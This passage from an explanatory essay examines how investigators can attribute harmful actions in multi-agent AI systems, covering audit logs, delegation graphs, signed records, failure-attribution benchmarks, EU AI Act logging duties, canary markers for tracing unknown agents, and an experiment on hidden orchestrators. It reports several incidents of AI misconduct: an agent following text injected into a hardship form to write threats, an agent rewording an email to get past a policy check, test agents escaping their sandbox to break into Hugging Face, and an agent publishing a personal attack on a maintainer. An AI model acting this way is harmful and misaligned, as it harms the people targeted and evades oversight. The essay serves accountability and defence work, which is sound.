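Suppose the lender's letter-sending tool logs one line each time an agent uses it. For the first threatening letter, the line might read "14:02, account: collections, letter to borrower 7731, sent". This is accurate, but it does not record which worker used the shared account, what the orchestrator instructed, or what goal the manager set.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the system picked the add-on during the run. An investigator can therefore see who acted last, but not who was further up the chain.

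Logs often omit failed attempts too. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a human approves the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether it was routine or an attempt to get round the check. The same would be true of a threatening letter that the lender's filter blocked twice before letting through.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the system obeyed the rule. Suppose the lender requires a manager's approval for any letter that mentions a home visit. If the log has no field for approvals, adding more lines of the same kind will not show whether a manager approved the letter.

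### A record that includes the chain of command

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes attaching six items to every logged action. SARC is a design for building rules into agent systems, and the name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. For one of the fourth worker's letters, the record might look like this:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Chain | The original principal and every agent through which the order passed | Manager (for the lender), orchestrator, fourth worker |
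| Planner | The agent that chose the action | Fourth worker |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | Fourth worker |
| Tool | The tool it called | Letter-sending service |
| Combined authority | What everyone in the chain had permission to do at that moment | Send letters to 250 named borrowers |
| Rules checked | The rules that the system tested, with the results | Borrower is on the list: passed |

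Unlike the ordinary log, the chain links the action to the manager. Planner and executor are separate fields because the agent that sends a letter may not have decided what to send. If the orchestrator had written the threat and told the worker to post it, the orchestrator would be the planner. The distinction is less clear if the orchestrator wrote "be firm" and the worker turned that into a threat. The worker would probably appear as the planner, and an investigator would still need to read the orchestrator's instruction.

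Combined authority is the overlap between the permissions of everyone in the chain. If the manager may contact all 1,000 borrowers by letter or phone, the orchestrator may use only letters, and the worker may write only to its own 250, then the worker may only send letters to those 250. If there is no overlap, the system refuses to act. Some actions need permission from several people. For example, both the manager and the legal team may have to approve a letter threatening court action. Besanson's default is that all of them must agree, unless the designers have said in advance that one is enough.

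An investigator can also learn from what the list of rules omits. If it has no rule about threats, the lender's system never checked the letters for them, which reveals more about the lender than about the worker.

Besanson arranges these records as a tree, with each worker's actions placed under the order that started that worker. The orchestrator must pass the workers' full records upwards rather than a summary. This prevents what Besanson calls "attribution dilution", where every action has a known author but its connection to the original principal becomes unclear after several handovers. Without the tree, the manager's copy might contain only "250 letters sent".

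Besanson also wrote a program that compares a log with the system's declared rules, and ran it on simulated purchasing tasks. The program needs no access to the model, but it accepts any chain that names someone and has some shared authority, so a log that named the wrong manager would pass. The simulation tested whether the system enforced its own rules, not whether an investigator could find the source of a harmful order.

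### Why the missing links may be impossible to reconstruct

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an operator with only ordinary logs cannot, in general, work out the chain of delegation later from timings and traces. A trace is an identifier that software attaches to a request and to everything the request sets off.

Suppose two managers at the lender give the same agent orders on the same afternoon, one to collect overdue money and the other to confirm borrowers' addresses. The log lists four records read and two letters sent. Each of these six actions could have come from either order, so there are 64 ways to divide them between the two, or 62 if each order led to at least one action.

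The proof generalises this. Call the set of logged actions *E*, and choose two different groups, *S* and *S′*, each containing some but not all of the actions in *E*. In one possible history, the actions in *S* belong to the first order and the rest to the second. In another, *S′* takes the place of *S*. No field in the log depends on this division, so both histories produce the same log. Any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both, and is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

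Mishra and Sharad also give a worked example with six actions. It fails as printed because the two divisions that are meant to differ group the same three actions together, but the general proof does not depend on the example.

The proof is short because it assumes that the log records who acted, what they did and when, but nothing that depends on the order behind the action. A log with the full text of every letter would often break that assumption, since a letter demanding £312 almost certainly came from the collection order. So investigators may well be able to trace a particular action to its order. But an operator cannot rely on this, and has to record the link when the action happens.

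### Separate records of authority and of cause

Mishra and Sharad propose keeping two graphs. An execution graph records which event caused which, as traces already do, and an authority graph records which delegation came from which. They need to be separate because one order can lead to several unconnected traces, for instance when workers run in parallel or one retries the next morning. A single trace can also contain actions under different orders.

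In their design, agents reach their tools through a gateway. It creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to a logged-in person or service, and attaches it to every action. When an agent delegates further, the new identifier points back to the old one, so a search for the manager's order also finds everything the four workers did. If the gateway cannot match an action to a delegation, it records "unknown", so an investigator knows that a link is missing and doesn't assume that nobody delegated the action. A session number alone would not be enough, because retries create new sessions and the number doesn't show which order led to another.

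In a test of older methods on a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, grouping actions by trace alone recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when tasks ran in parallel, and 4% when there were many retries. Where agents started other agents, one method left more than 10,000 possible groupings. The paper's text and results table attribute some scores to different methods, so the ranking of the older methods is unclear.

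The new scheme scored perfectly on every action that passed through the gateway, which was almost guaranteed because the experiment treated the gateway's own record as the truth. Mishra and Sharad also chose settings that would expose the weaknesses of the older methods, and both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often real investigations fail. The overhead figures are more useful, although they come from a small trial. The scheme added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls.

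The authority graph has the same gap as an agent identifier. Letters that the fourth worker wrote after following the hidden text in the hardship form would still appear under the manager's order. Surapani and colleagues therefore pair this graph with a second one that records where content came from, such as the user, a retrieved document or a tool. The second graph would show that the worker had read an outsider's form before it wrote the first threat. This would not prove that the form caused the threat, but an investigator would know to remove the form and run the worker again to test whether it did.

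### Scoring ten actions from the debt case

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log preserves the chain. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log contains the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the original principal. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links an investigator can trace back from the agent that acted before reaching a gap.

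The table shows both measures for ten actions from the lender's campaign. One action has a longer chain because the fourth worker started its own helper agent.

| Action | True chain | Links in the log | Recovered | Complete? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Orchestrator reads the list of accounts | Orchestrator, manager | Both | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 2. Worker 1 reads its records | Worker 1, orchestrator, manager | All | 3 of 3 | Yes |
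| 3. Worker 1 sends a reminder | Worker 1, orchestrator, manager | All | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 4. Worker 2 sends a reminder | Worker 2, orchestrator, manager | All | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 5. Worker 3 sends a reminder | Worker 3, orchestrator, manager | Manager missing | 2 of 3 | No |
| 6. Worker 4 reads its records | Worker 4, orchestrator, manager | All | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 7. Worker 4 reads a hardship form | Worker 4, orchestrator, manager | All | 3 of 3 | Yes |
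| 8. Worker 4 sends a threat | Worker 4, orchestrator, manager | Worker 4 only | 1 of 3 | No |
| 9. Worker 4 sends another threat | Worker 4, orchestrator, manager | Orchestrator missing | 1 of 3 | No |
| 10. Helper looks up an employer | Helper, worker 4, orchestrator, manager | Helper and worker 4 | 2 of 4 | No |

Six of the ten chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 0.6. The recovered links total 23, so the depth is 2.3, compared with 3.0 if nothing were missing. Action 9 scores only 1 even though the manager appears in the log, because the orchestrator is missing and nothing else connects the manager to the worker.

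The 60% completeness score doesn't show that both threats are among the broken chains. The score would be the same if the chains were complete for both threats and broken for all three reminders, but the investigation would be much easier. The score also depends on which actions count as relevant. If only the five letters count, completeness falls to 40% and depth to 2.0.

The measures must count relevant actions that never reached the log. An eleventh action that left no record would reduce completeness to 6 out of 11, but a lender that calculated the score from its own log would miss it. Calculating the score correctly requires already knowing the true chains, so the measures are better suited to testing a system with planted orders before it goes live than to investigating a complaint.

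Existing tools may do badly on such a test. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them and records the result, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It records which agent made the call and in which session, but not the full chain above it. They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they built, and that they have not audited a working system from start to finish.

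### How signatures protect the record

A complete log is of little use if the lender can edit it after a complaint. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Level 2:** each entry includes a hash of the one before. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does, so editing one entry breaks every later link.
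- **Level 3:** the system also signs the entries digitally, so that outsiders can check them.

A lender that signs its log only after a complaint arrives proves nothing about what happened to the log before then.

Signatures are especially useful when the chain of delegation crosses from one company to another. Suppose the lender's orchestrator had passed the letters to an agent run by an outside supplier. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose two kinds of evidence that would help here. The supplier's software signs a hash of each letter it releases, which fixes the exact wording, and a separate record shows who delegated the work. The agent never holds the signing key, so it cannot produce a signature itself.

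They compared three designs for the delegation record. The times are averages for checking the delegation record alone, at a depth of five.

| Design | What the supplier signs | Must the lender sign too? | Time to check | If a thief has the supplier's key |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Linked list | A hash of the lender's record | No | 24.3 microseconds | The thief can invent an order from the lender |
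| Merkle chain | One hash that summarises the whole chain so far | No | 72.7 microseconds | The thief can invent an order from the lender |
| Co-signed graph | The full details of the handover | Yes | 499.2 microseconds | The check rejects the invented order |

With a linked list or Merkle chain, a thief could write a threatening letter, calculate the hash from the lender's visible record and sign the result with the stolen key. The lender would then appear to have ordered the letter. The co-signed graph prevents this because the thief cannot produce the lender's signature.

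Even the slowest check takes half a millisecond. Liu and Yu also ran 30 complete tasks under each of three conditions on one computer, with real agents and a language model. Tasks took an average of 771 milliseconds without any evidence, 826 with the linked list and 813 with the co-signed graph. The linked list was slower despite being the simpler design, so chance probably accounts for much of these differences. On cloud servers in three locations, issuing a co-signed record took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0, not counting the time added by encrypted connections. The practical drawback is that the lender's system must be online to sign each handover, and the delegation fails if it doesn't respond.

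A signature does not show that a letter was lawful or that anyone meant to send it. If hidden text made the supplier's agent write a threat, the supplier's software would still sign it. The scheme also depends on the supplier's software being trustworthy, and two colluding companies can forge anything.

The biggest limitation of all three designs is that whoever holds a company's key can rewrite the part of the chain within that company. In the original debt case, all five agents belong to the lender, which holds its own key, so it could replace a harsh instruction with a polite one and sign the whole chain again. The lender could make its record more credible by sending a hash of each day's log to an outside body, which could detect any later change.

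If the log has disappeared, the letters may still contain some evidence. Nian and colleagues tested a method that uses a secret key to slightly skew each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time. The method works only if the operator switched it on beforehand, and it can show which agent wrote a threat but not who ordered it.

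### Finding the faulty agent in a full log

An investigator with a complete and trustworthy log still has to read it, and a long run may contain hundreds of steps. Researchers have tried to automate this reading. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, which tests whether software can identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step at which it went wrong.

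The first results were poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) says the original study identified the right step 25.5% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. Identifying the agent was easier than identifying the step. In *AgenTracer* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1, when also given the correct answer to the task, identified the right agent in 57% of cases from hand-built systems and 67% of cases from automatically generated ones. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that reads the log step by step identified the agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the step in 22% to 27%, depending on the model.

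The logs in the Who&When benchmark record what each agent produced but not the instructions it received, a flaw that matters for hidden controllers. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that nobody could reliably find the cause of failure from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built a new benchmark from 220 failed runs with full logs, then removed parts of the logs to measure the effect.

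| What the software could use | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Log without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Log without inputs or the description of the system | 54% | 17% |
| Full log, plus the ability to run the system again | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The inputs include the orders each agent received. Without them, accuracy in identifying the step fell by more than a third, which is good evidence for recording instructions as well as actions. All four rows assume that the software has the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full log was 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

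The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may do better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026, on Who&When and on 1,140 longer runs that averaged 156 steps. Its method selects the parts of the log that show how agents handed work to each other. It found the exact step more often than the best rival in all four main tests, but only by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points. The larger gain was that the model had to process 66% to 90% less text.

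Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from the handovers between agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests because software already identifies their failures almost perfectly. One of its benchmarks, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures, each made by planting one error in a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). The researchers kept only the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is certain.

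*Structural Baselines* cites researchers who argue that real failures often have no single decisive step. It also warns that the position of the labelled errors can distort the scores. If the errors tend to occur at similar points in a run, software can score well by picking those points without analysing the log.

### Why the faulty agent is not the answer

Even perfect accuracy on these benchmarks would not tell the borrower who should compensate her, because the correct answer is always an agent or another part of the system. The benchmarks also define blame in a way that suits engineers and may help them decide what to repair. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, if one agent makes a mistake and a later agent assigned to catch it misses it, the failure belongs to the later agent. If the lender had installed a checking agent that approved the threats, the correct answer would be the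 checker, not the agent that wrote them. A court would be more interested in why the lender relied on the checker.

Human experts do not always agree on the answer either. Before discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on legal responsibility, where the parties have money at stake, is likely to be harder to reach.

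Suppose the lender's complete record shows that the manager typed a neutral goal, the orchestrator passed on a neutral instruction, the fourth worker wrote threats, and the system did not check any rule about tone. The lender can still blame the developer for selling it a model with a dangerous tendency, and the developer can reply that the lender should have read the letters. The record establishes what happened, which narrows the dispute to what each of them should have done.

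### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) is the most prominent law that requires AI systems to keep logs, but the duty applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records financial law already requires.

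Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date for a particular system depends on the amendment's final form.

The lender may fall outside these duties. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but does not mention debt collection. The Act would also not cover a British lender unless it did business in the EU or people there received its system's output.

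Article 12 requires covered systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. It does not mention delegation between agents. A regulator could argue that these events include the order behind a harmful letter, but a provider that logged only the letters could argue that it had done enough. Besanson thinks the Act's rules on human oversight and on monitoring after sale call for a record that separates delegated decisions from autonomous ones. This is an interpretation, because neither rule prescribes the six fields.

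The words "under their control" create a further difficulty when a chain spans two companies. If the lender ran the orchestrator and a supplier ran the workers, each would keep its own part of the record, and the logging rules would not require either to join the parts together. Six months is also short compared with the six years a claimant in England usually has to sue for breach of contract, so a borrower could bring her claim in time and find that both companies had lawfully deleted their logs.

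## Tracing an agent whose owner is unknown

An investigator who wants to read an audit trail must first know who keeps it. The borrower who received the Daniel Marsh letter does not know, and if the lender never gave its agents an identifier, she has no register to search. She has only the letter, the date it arrived and perhaps an email address for replies. The company that hosts the model knows which account paid for each call, but it does not know that one of those calls produced a threat.

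Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, attribute the difficulty to this split. They call the host the vendor, which may be the model's developer or a separate firm that runs other companies' models. They point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since both leave traces in the same networks and accounts. But the traces a victim can see don't identify the vendor or the account, and the vendor can't work out from a complaint which of its many simultaneous sessions to look at.

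### How OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they had the same case

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the timeline within hours. It still did not know who was responsible, or whether the agents ran on a hosted model or one the attacker had downloaded.

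OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access, and they had got out.

OpenAI's later technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in the test, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its investigators knew the intruder had them. The investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside service that OpenAI had just discovered its agents were using.

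The match came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, even though OpenAI was the developer, operator and vendor and could search its own records without asking anyone. If an OpenAI customer had been running the agents, the evidence would have been spread across three organisations.

The agents had also worked through four accounts that belonged to other people, each on a different outside service. An investigator who traced the attack to one of those accounts and stopped there would have blamed the account's owner, who had nothing to do with it.

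### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally.

Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where it had offered the code. His account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours, and published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it did not identify the owner. He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's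 accounts.

Someone did come forward anonymously as the operator. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's next post, in which the operator calls the agent a social experiment and denies ordering the attack. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Most of the operator's messages to it were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". After the attack, the operator told the agent to be more professional but left it running for another six days.

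Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. These are the victim's estimates, though he gives evidence for each. The operator could publish on the agent's blog, which shows that they controlled the blog but not who they are. The story about the short messages may also be invented. It could have been checked against the vendors' logs, but Shambaugh had only the activity records on GitHub.

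### What timing reveals

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to draw similar inferences about a whole forum. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Some posts about machine consciousness, a new religion and hostility to humanity made international news, and Li wanted to know whether people had prompted them.

Moltbook's agents normally woke at set intervals of four hours or more to read and post. When a person tells an agent to post right away, the gaps between its posts become irregular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours have the same average but give a value well over 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

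Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of the six viral topics that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify, and Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on.

The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents needed new login tokens. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that agents with an attentive human came back sooner. But Li also reports a high share of regular posters over the first three days, and attributes this to their needing no manual reset and returning before the humans did. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown supports the method less strongly than Li suggests.

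Regular timing is also poor evidence that nobody is in charge. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that files written by humans set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. An operator could use such a file to tell the agent to harass someone, then leave it alone. The agent would follow the instruction every four hours, and Li's method would class it as autonomous. Some posters may not have been agents at all. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that the accounts it studied were agents, and Li cites a 404 Media investigation which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

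The best evidence about who was behind the agents came from that same flaw. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. The account records showed about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, which could not be determined from timing.

Websites can learn a little more from how a visiting agent behaves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents by their network signals, their actions in the browser and the timing of their requests. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) found that the length and variability of an agent's pauses were the most useful clues. These methods can distinguish between agent products, but not between customers using the same product. They could still help an investigator decide which vendor to ask first.

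### Planting a marker for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the victim's evidence with the vendor's. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in something the agent will read. They call the marker a "canary". The agent passes the canary to the model along with everything else, so the canary ends up in the vendor's log next to an account.

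Suppose the Daniel Marsh letter gives an email address for replies, and the borrower takes it to such a body. The search would go like this:

1. With her consent, an investigator replies in her name and includes an invented reference, "HX-4471-QD".
2. The agent answers at 10:17, so it must have read the message shortly before. The investigator chooses a window from 10:00 to 10:30 to allow for delays and for clocks that disagree.
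3. The investigator sends the reference and the window to every vendor that takes part in the scheme.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that half-hour and lists any that contain the reference.
5. The vendor with a match can warn or suspend the account, or pass the details to the investigator under the appropriate legal process.

This would lead to the lender's account, but it might not identify the worker that wrote the threat. A different worker may be answering the emails, and the investigator would need the lender's logs to find out.

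Exact codes can be lost before they reach the model. Speech recognition may transcribe them wrongly, a browsing tool may strip them out, and a long conversation may reach the model only as a summary. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, the topic or the layout of a page. A classifier can recognise these even when the wording has changed.

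One such property is weak evidence, since a vendor's logs contain many sessions with angry customers. The investigator therefore secretly picks *k* properties from a longer list and works all of them into the message. The vendor reports a session only if it detects at least *m* of these *k* properties, that is, if |*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*, where *K* is the set of planted properties and *F* is the set the vendor detects in the session.

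Suppose *k* is five and each property occurs independently in 20% of ordinary sessions. About 67% of ordinary sessions would contain at least one property, but only 0.7% would contain four or more. Real properties are not independent, since an angry customer is probably more likely to mention a complaint, so researchers have to measure the actual rate of false matches.

The method is harder to use on an agent that accepts no replies, because the investigator must predict where it will go next and leave markers there. A wrong prediction produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone either. The method also requires the agent to be still running. It may be possible to trace an agent that has stopped, because any sufficiently long and unusual passage that the agent has read can serve as an exact marker. An email that the borrower sent last week might be enough, provided the vendor still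 has the log.

### Results in three settings

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator did nothing to remove them. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every unique code they planted in a server's response during security exercises. Codes in web pages were less reliable, because the software that prepares a page for the model sometimes discards part of it.

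They tested markers of meaning on synthetic conversations, web pages from a public archive, and an agent that attempted 15 purpose-built security exercises. The table gives the results with five planted markers and no attempt at evasion.

| Setting | Markers required | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases that matched |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
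| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A stricter rule reduces false matches but misses more real ones. When the vendor had to find all five markers on a web page, false matches fell to 2.0% and detection to 86.3%.

Even a low rate of false matches can produce a long list. Suppose 10,000 sessions were active in the borrower's half-hour and only one was the lender's. At the rates for conversations, the search would probably find the lender's session, along with about 150 unrelated ones. With nine markers and a threshold of six, the false-match rate was 0.2%, which would give about 20 unrelated sessions, but the search would miss the lender's session about one time in five.

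Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for someone to review. An investigator could shorten the list by sending a second message with different markers. If the errors were independent, only two or three of the 10,000 would match by chance both times. But an honest company that handles many angry complaints would be more likely than others to match twice.

None of the tests used a vendor's real logs. In two of the three settings, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made the markers easier to detect. The false-match rate for security exercises comes from only 150 sessions, so a single error changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The speed test for exact codes covered at most 13,000 documents, and a large vendor may have far more to search. An operator who tries to evade the search can lower the detection rate, sharply in some settings,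 though this often makes the agent somewhat worse at its own work.

### Agents without a vendor, and vendors who do not help

An agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines leaves no log with a vendor. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents, but argue that malicious operators also prefer hosted models because those models are the most capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

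That argument is convincing for espionage but less so for threatening letters or a hostile blog post, which a much weaker model can write. Downloadable models can also do demanding work. Hugging Face used one on its own infrastructure to analyse the attack on its systems, after the safety filters of hosted models had blocked the job. If a search finds nothing, the agent may be running on a private machine, but the investigator may also have asked the wrong vendors, or the marker may never have reached the model.

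The protocol relies on vendors to keep their logs, link them correctly to accounts and search them honestly. Switching between vendors, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would not necessarily defeat it, because whichever vendor handled the marked message would have the match. The investigator would need only that vendor to take part.

A more serious problem arises if the vendor is itself a suspect. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, argues that accountability after the event fails because "the record is produced by the suspects". OpenAI came forward once it made the connection, but a less candid company could have said its search found nothing.

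*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends contracts that set deadlines for reporting incidents and preserve evidence for joint investigations. OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, so the two companies could have agreed on such terms in advance. But the borrower has no contract with the vendor and does not know who the vendor is.

### Searching everyone's logs to find one account

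A search of half an hour of logs covers everyone who used the vendor's models in that time. Under the protocol, the vendor runs the search itself and does not show unrelated conversations to the investigator. But if 150 customers match by mistake, someone has to review 150 innocent accounts. The vendor also keeps the request secret from the operator, so these customers may never learn of it or have a chance to object.

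American courts are dealing with a similar problem in "geofence" warrants. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the court's definition of these as warrants seeking information about phones that were near a crime scene around the time of the crime. Police used one to get location data from Google after a credit union robbery in Virginia. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

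*Chatrie* concerns location data and does not settle what police may do with AI logs. A marker search is structured like a geofence search, but with a message in place of a location. A search for an invented code is much narrower than a geofence search, because nobody else should have that code. A search for mood and topic is closer to a geofence search, since it can pick out people who happened to be writing about similar things at the time.

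The same technique would work on agents that have done nothing wrong. An official could send a marked message to an anonymous critic whose agent reads her email, and so find out which account is hers. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, keep auditable records of them, and review each one before acting. But they would let platform abuse teams and infrastructure providers make requests, as well as the police. It would be safer to require a court order before a vendor reveals a name to any of them.

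### From an account to a person

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, defines accountability as a reliable way, subject to proper legal procedure, to trace an agent's actions to a specific person or organisation that the law can hold responsible. The marker protocol traces an agent only to an account. The account holder may be a company, a student who sold the login, or a victim of identity theft. If the lender had bought its agents as a service, the account might belong to the supplier, and only the supplier's records would show which customer was involved.

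Finding the right account holder may still not reveal who gave the order. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with cyber operations by states, treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's system acted and OpenAI had deployed it, but OpenAI says nobody there intended the intrusion. In the debt case, a match would link the emails to the lender's account but leave open whether the manager wanted threats.

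Investigators have the same difficulty with shell companies, which have little or no business of their own and may exist to hold money or property for someone else. The registered director may be a nominee, so investigators follow payments and messages and question staff until they find the person who gives the instructions. Chocron and colleagues accept that similar methods, which combine platform records, financial trails and legal process, are enough for individual incidents involving agents. But they object that each investigation is slow and that agents will cause too many incidents to handle this way.

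The older method might well be quicker for the borrower. If the letter names a bank account for payment, the bank knows whose account it is, and bank records usually survive for years after a company stops trading. MJ Rathbun's blog post asked for no money, so there was no payment to follow, and a marker would have been more useful. But someone would have had to plant it while the agent was still active, because an agent that its operator has switched off will not read new messages.

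## Telling worker agents who directs them

Tracing starts only after a letter has reached somebody. The fourth worker reads its instructions before it writes the letter, so it could in principle notice an improper order in time to stop it. At present it may not know who gave the order or whether they had the right to give it. The lender could easily add this information to its workers' instructions, but it is less clear that doing so would improve the letters. The most direct evidence comes from Fukui's experiment on hidden orchestrators, published in March 2026.

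### Five agents with a leader, a hidden orchestrator or neither

Fukui ran 365 simulations, each with five agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. Each agent had a fixed personality. One of them, Emma, had the character of a cooperative leader. The agents worked under one of three arrangements:

- With a visible leader, everyone knew that Emma led the team. At three set turns Emma sent round a summary under that name.
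- With a hidden orchestrator, Emma edited and redistributed the discussion at the same turns. The other four saw only a notice that "Team policy has been updated", and their prompts described them as equal team members.
- With no leader, all five were equals and nobody edited anything.

Some teams received only a description of their roles. Others also received long ethical instructions, with six principles and an order to check every reply against them.

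In 180 of the simulations, the agents lived together in a building run by an automated system, whose demands got worse over 15 turns. It asked for political statements and sexual disclosures, and finally told the group to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. In the other 185, the agents reviewed a software specification. For 125 of these reviews, Fukui had planted three errors in it: a logical contradiction, a security hole, and employee monitoring with the opt-out buried deep in a settings menu. The remaining 60 used a version without them.

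The agents could speak publicly, whisper to particular teammates or write privately, in messages that only the researcher could read. The main outcome in the group scenario was a "dissociation index" (*DI*), calculated for each team:

*DI* = *z*(private share) + *z*(protective words) − *z*(sexual words)

The private share is the proportion of the team's actions that were private messages. The other two terms are counts of words from a list of protective language and a list of sexual language. The *z* converts each figure into the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average of all teams, so the three can be added. A team that was one standard deviation above average on private messages, half a standard deviation above on protective words and average on sexual words would score 1.5.

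### Results

The table gives the main results for teams with the long ethical instructions. Both *g* and *d* express the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Measure | Averages | Difference |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hidden orchestrator and visible leader | Dissociation index of the team | 0.65 and −0.34 | *g* = 0.975 (95% interval 0.481 to 1.548) |
| Visible leader and no leader | Dissociation index of the team | −0.34 and −0.08 | *g* = −0.315 (may be chance) |
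| Hidden orchestrator and its own workers | Private share of actions | 43.7% and 11.2% | *d* = 3.56 |
| Workers under a hidden orchestrator and leaderless agents | Private share of actions | 11.2% and 6.1% | *d* = 0.50 |

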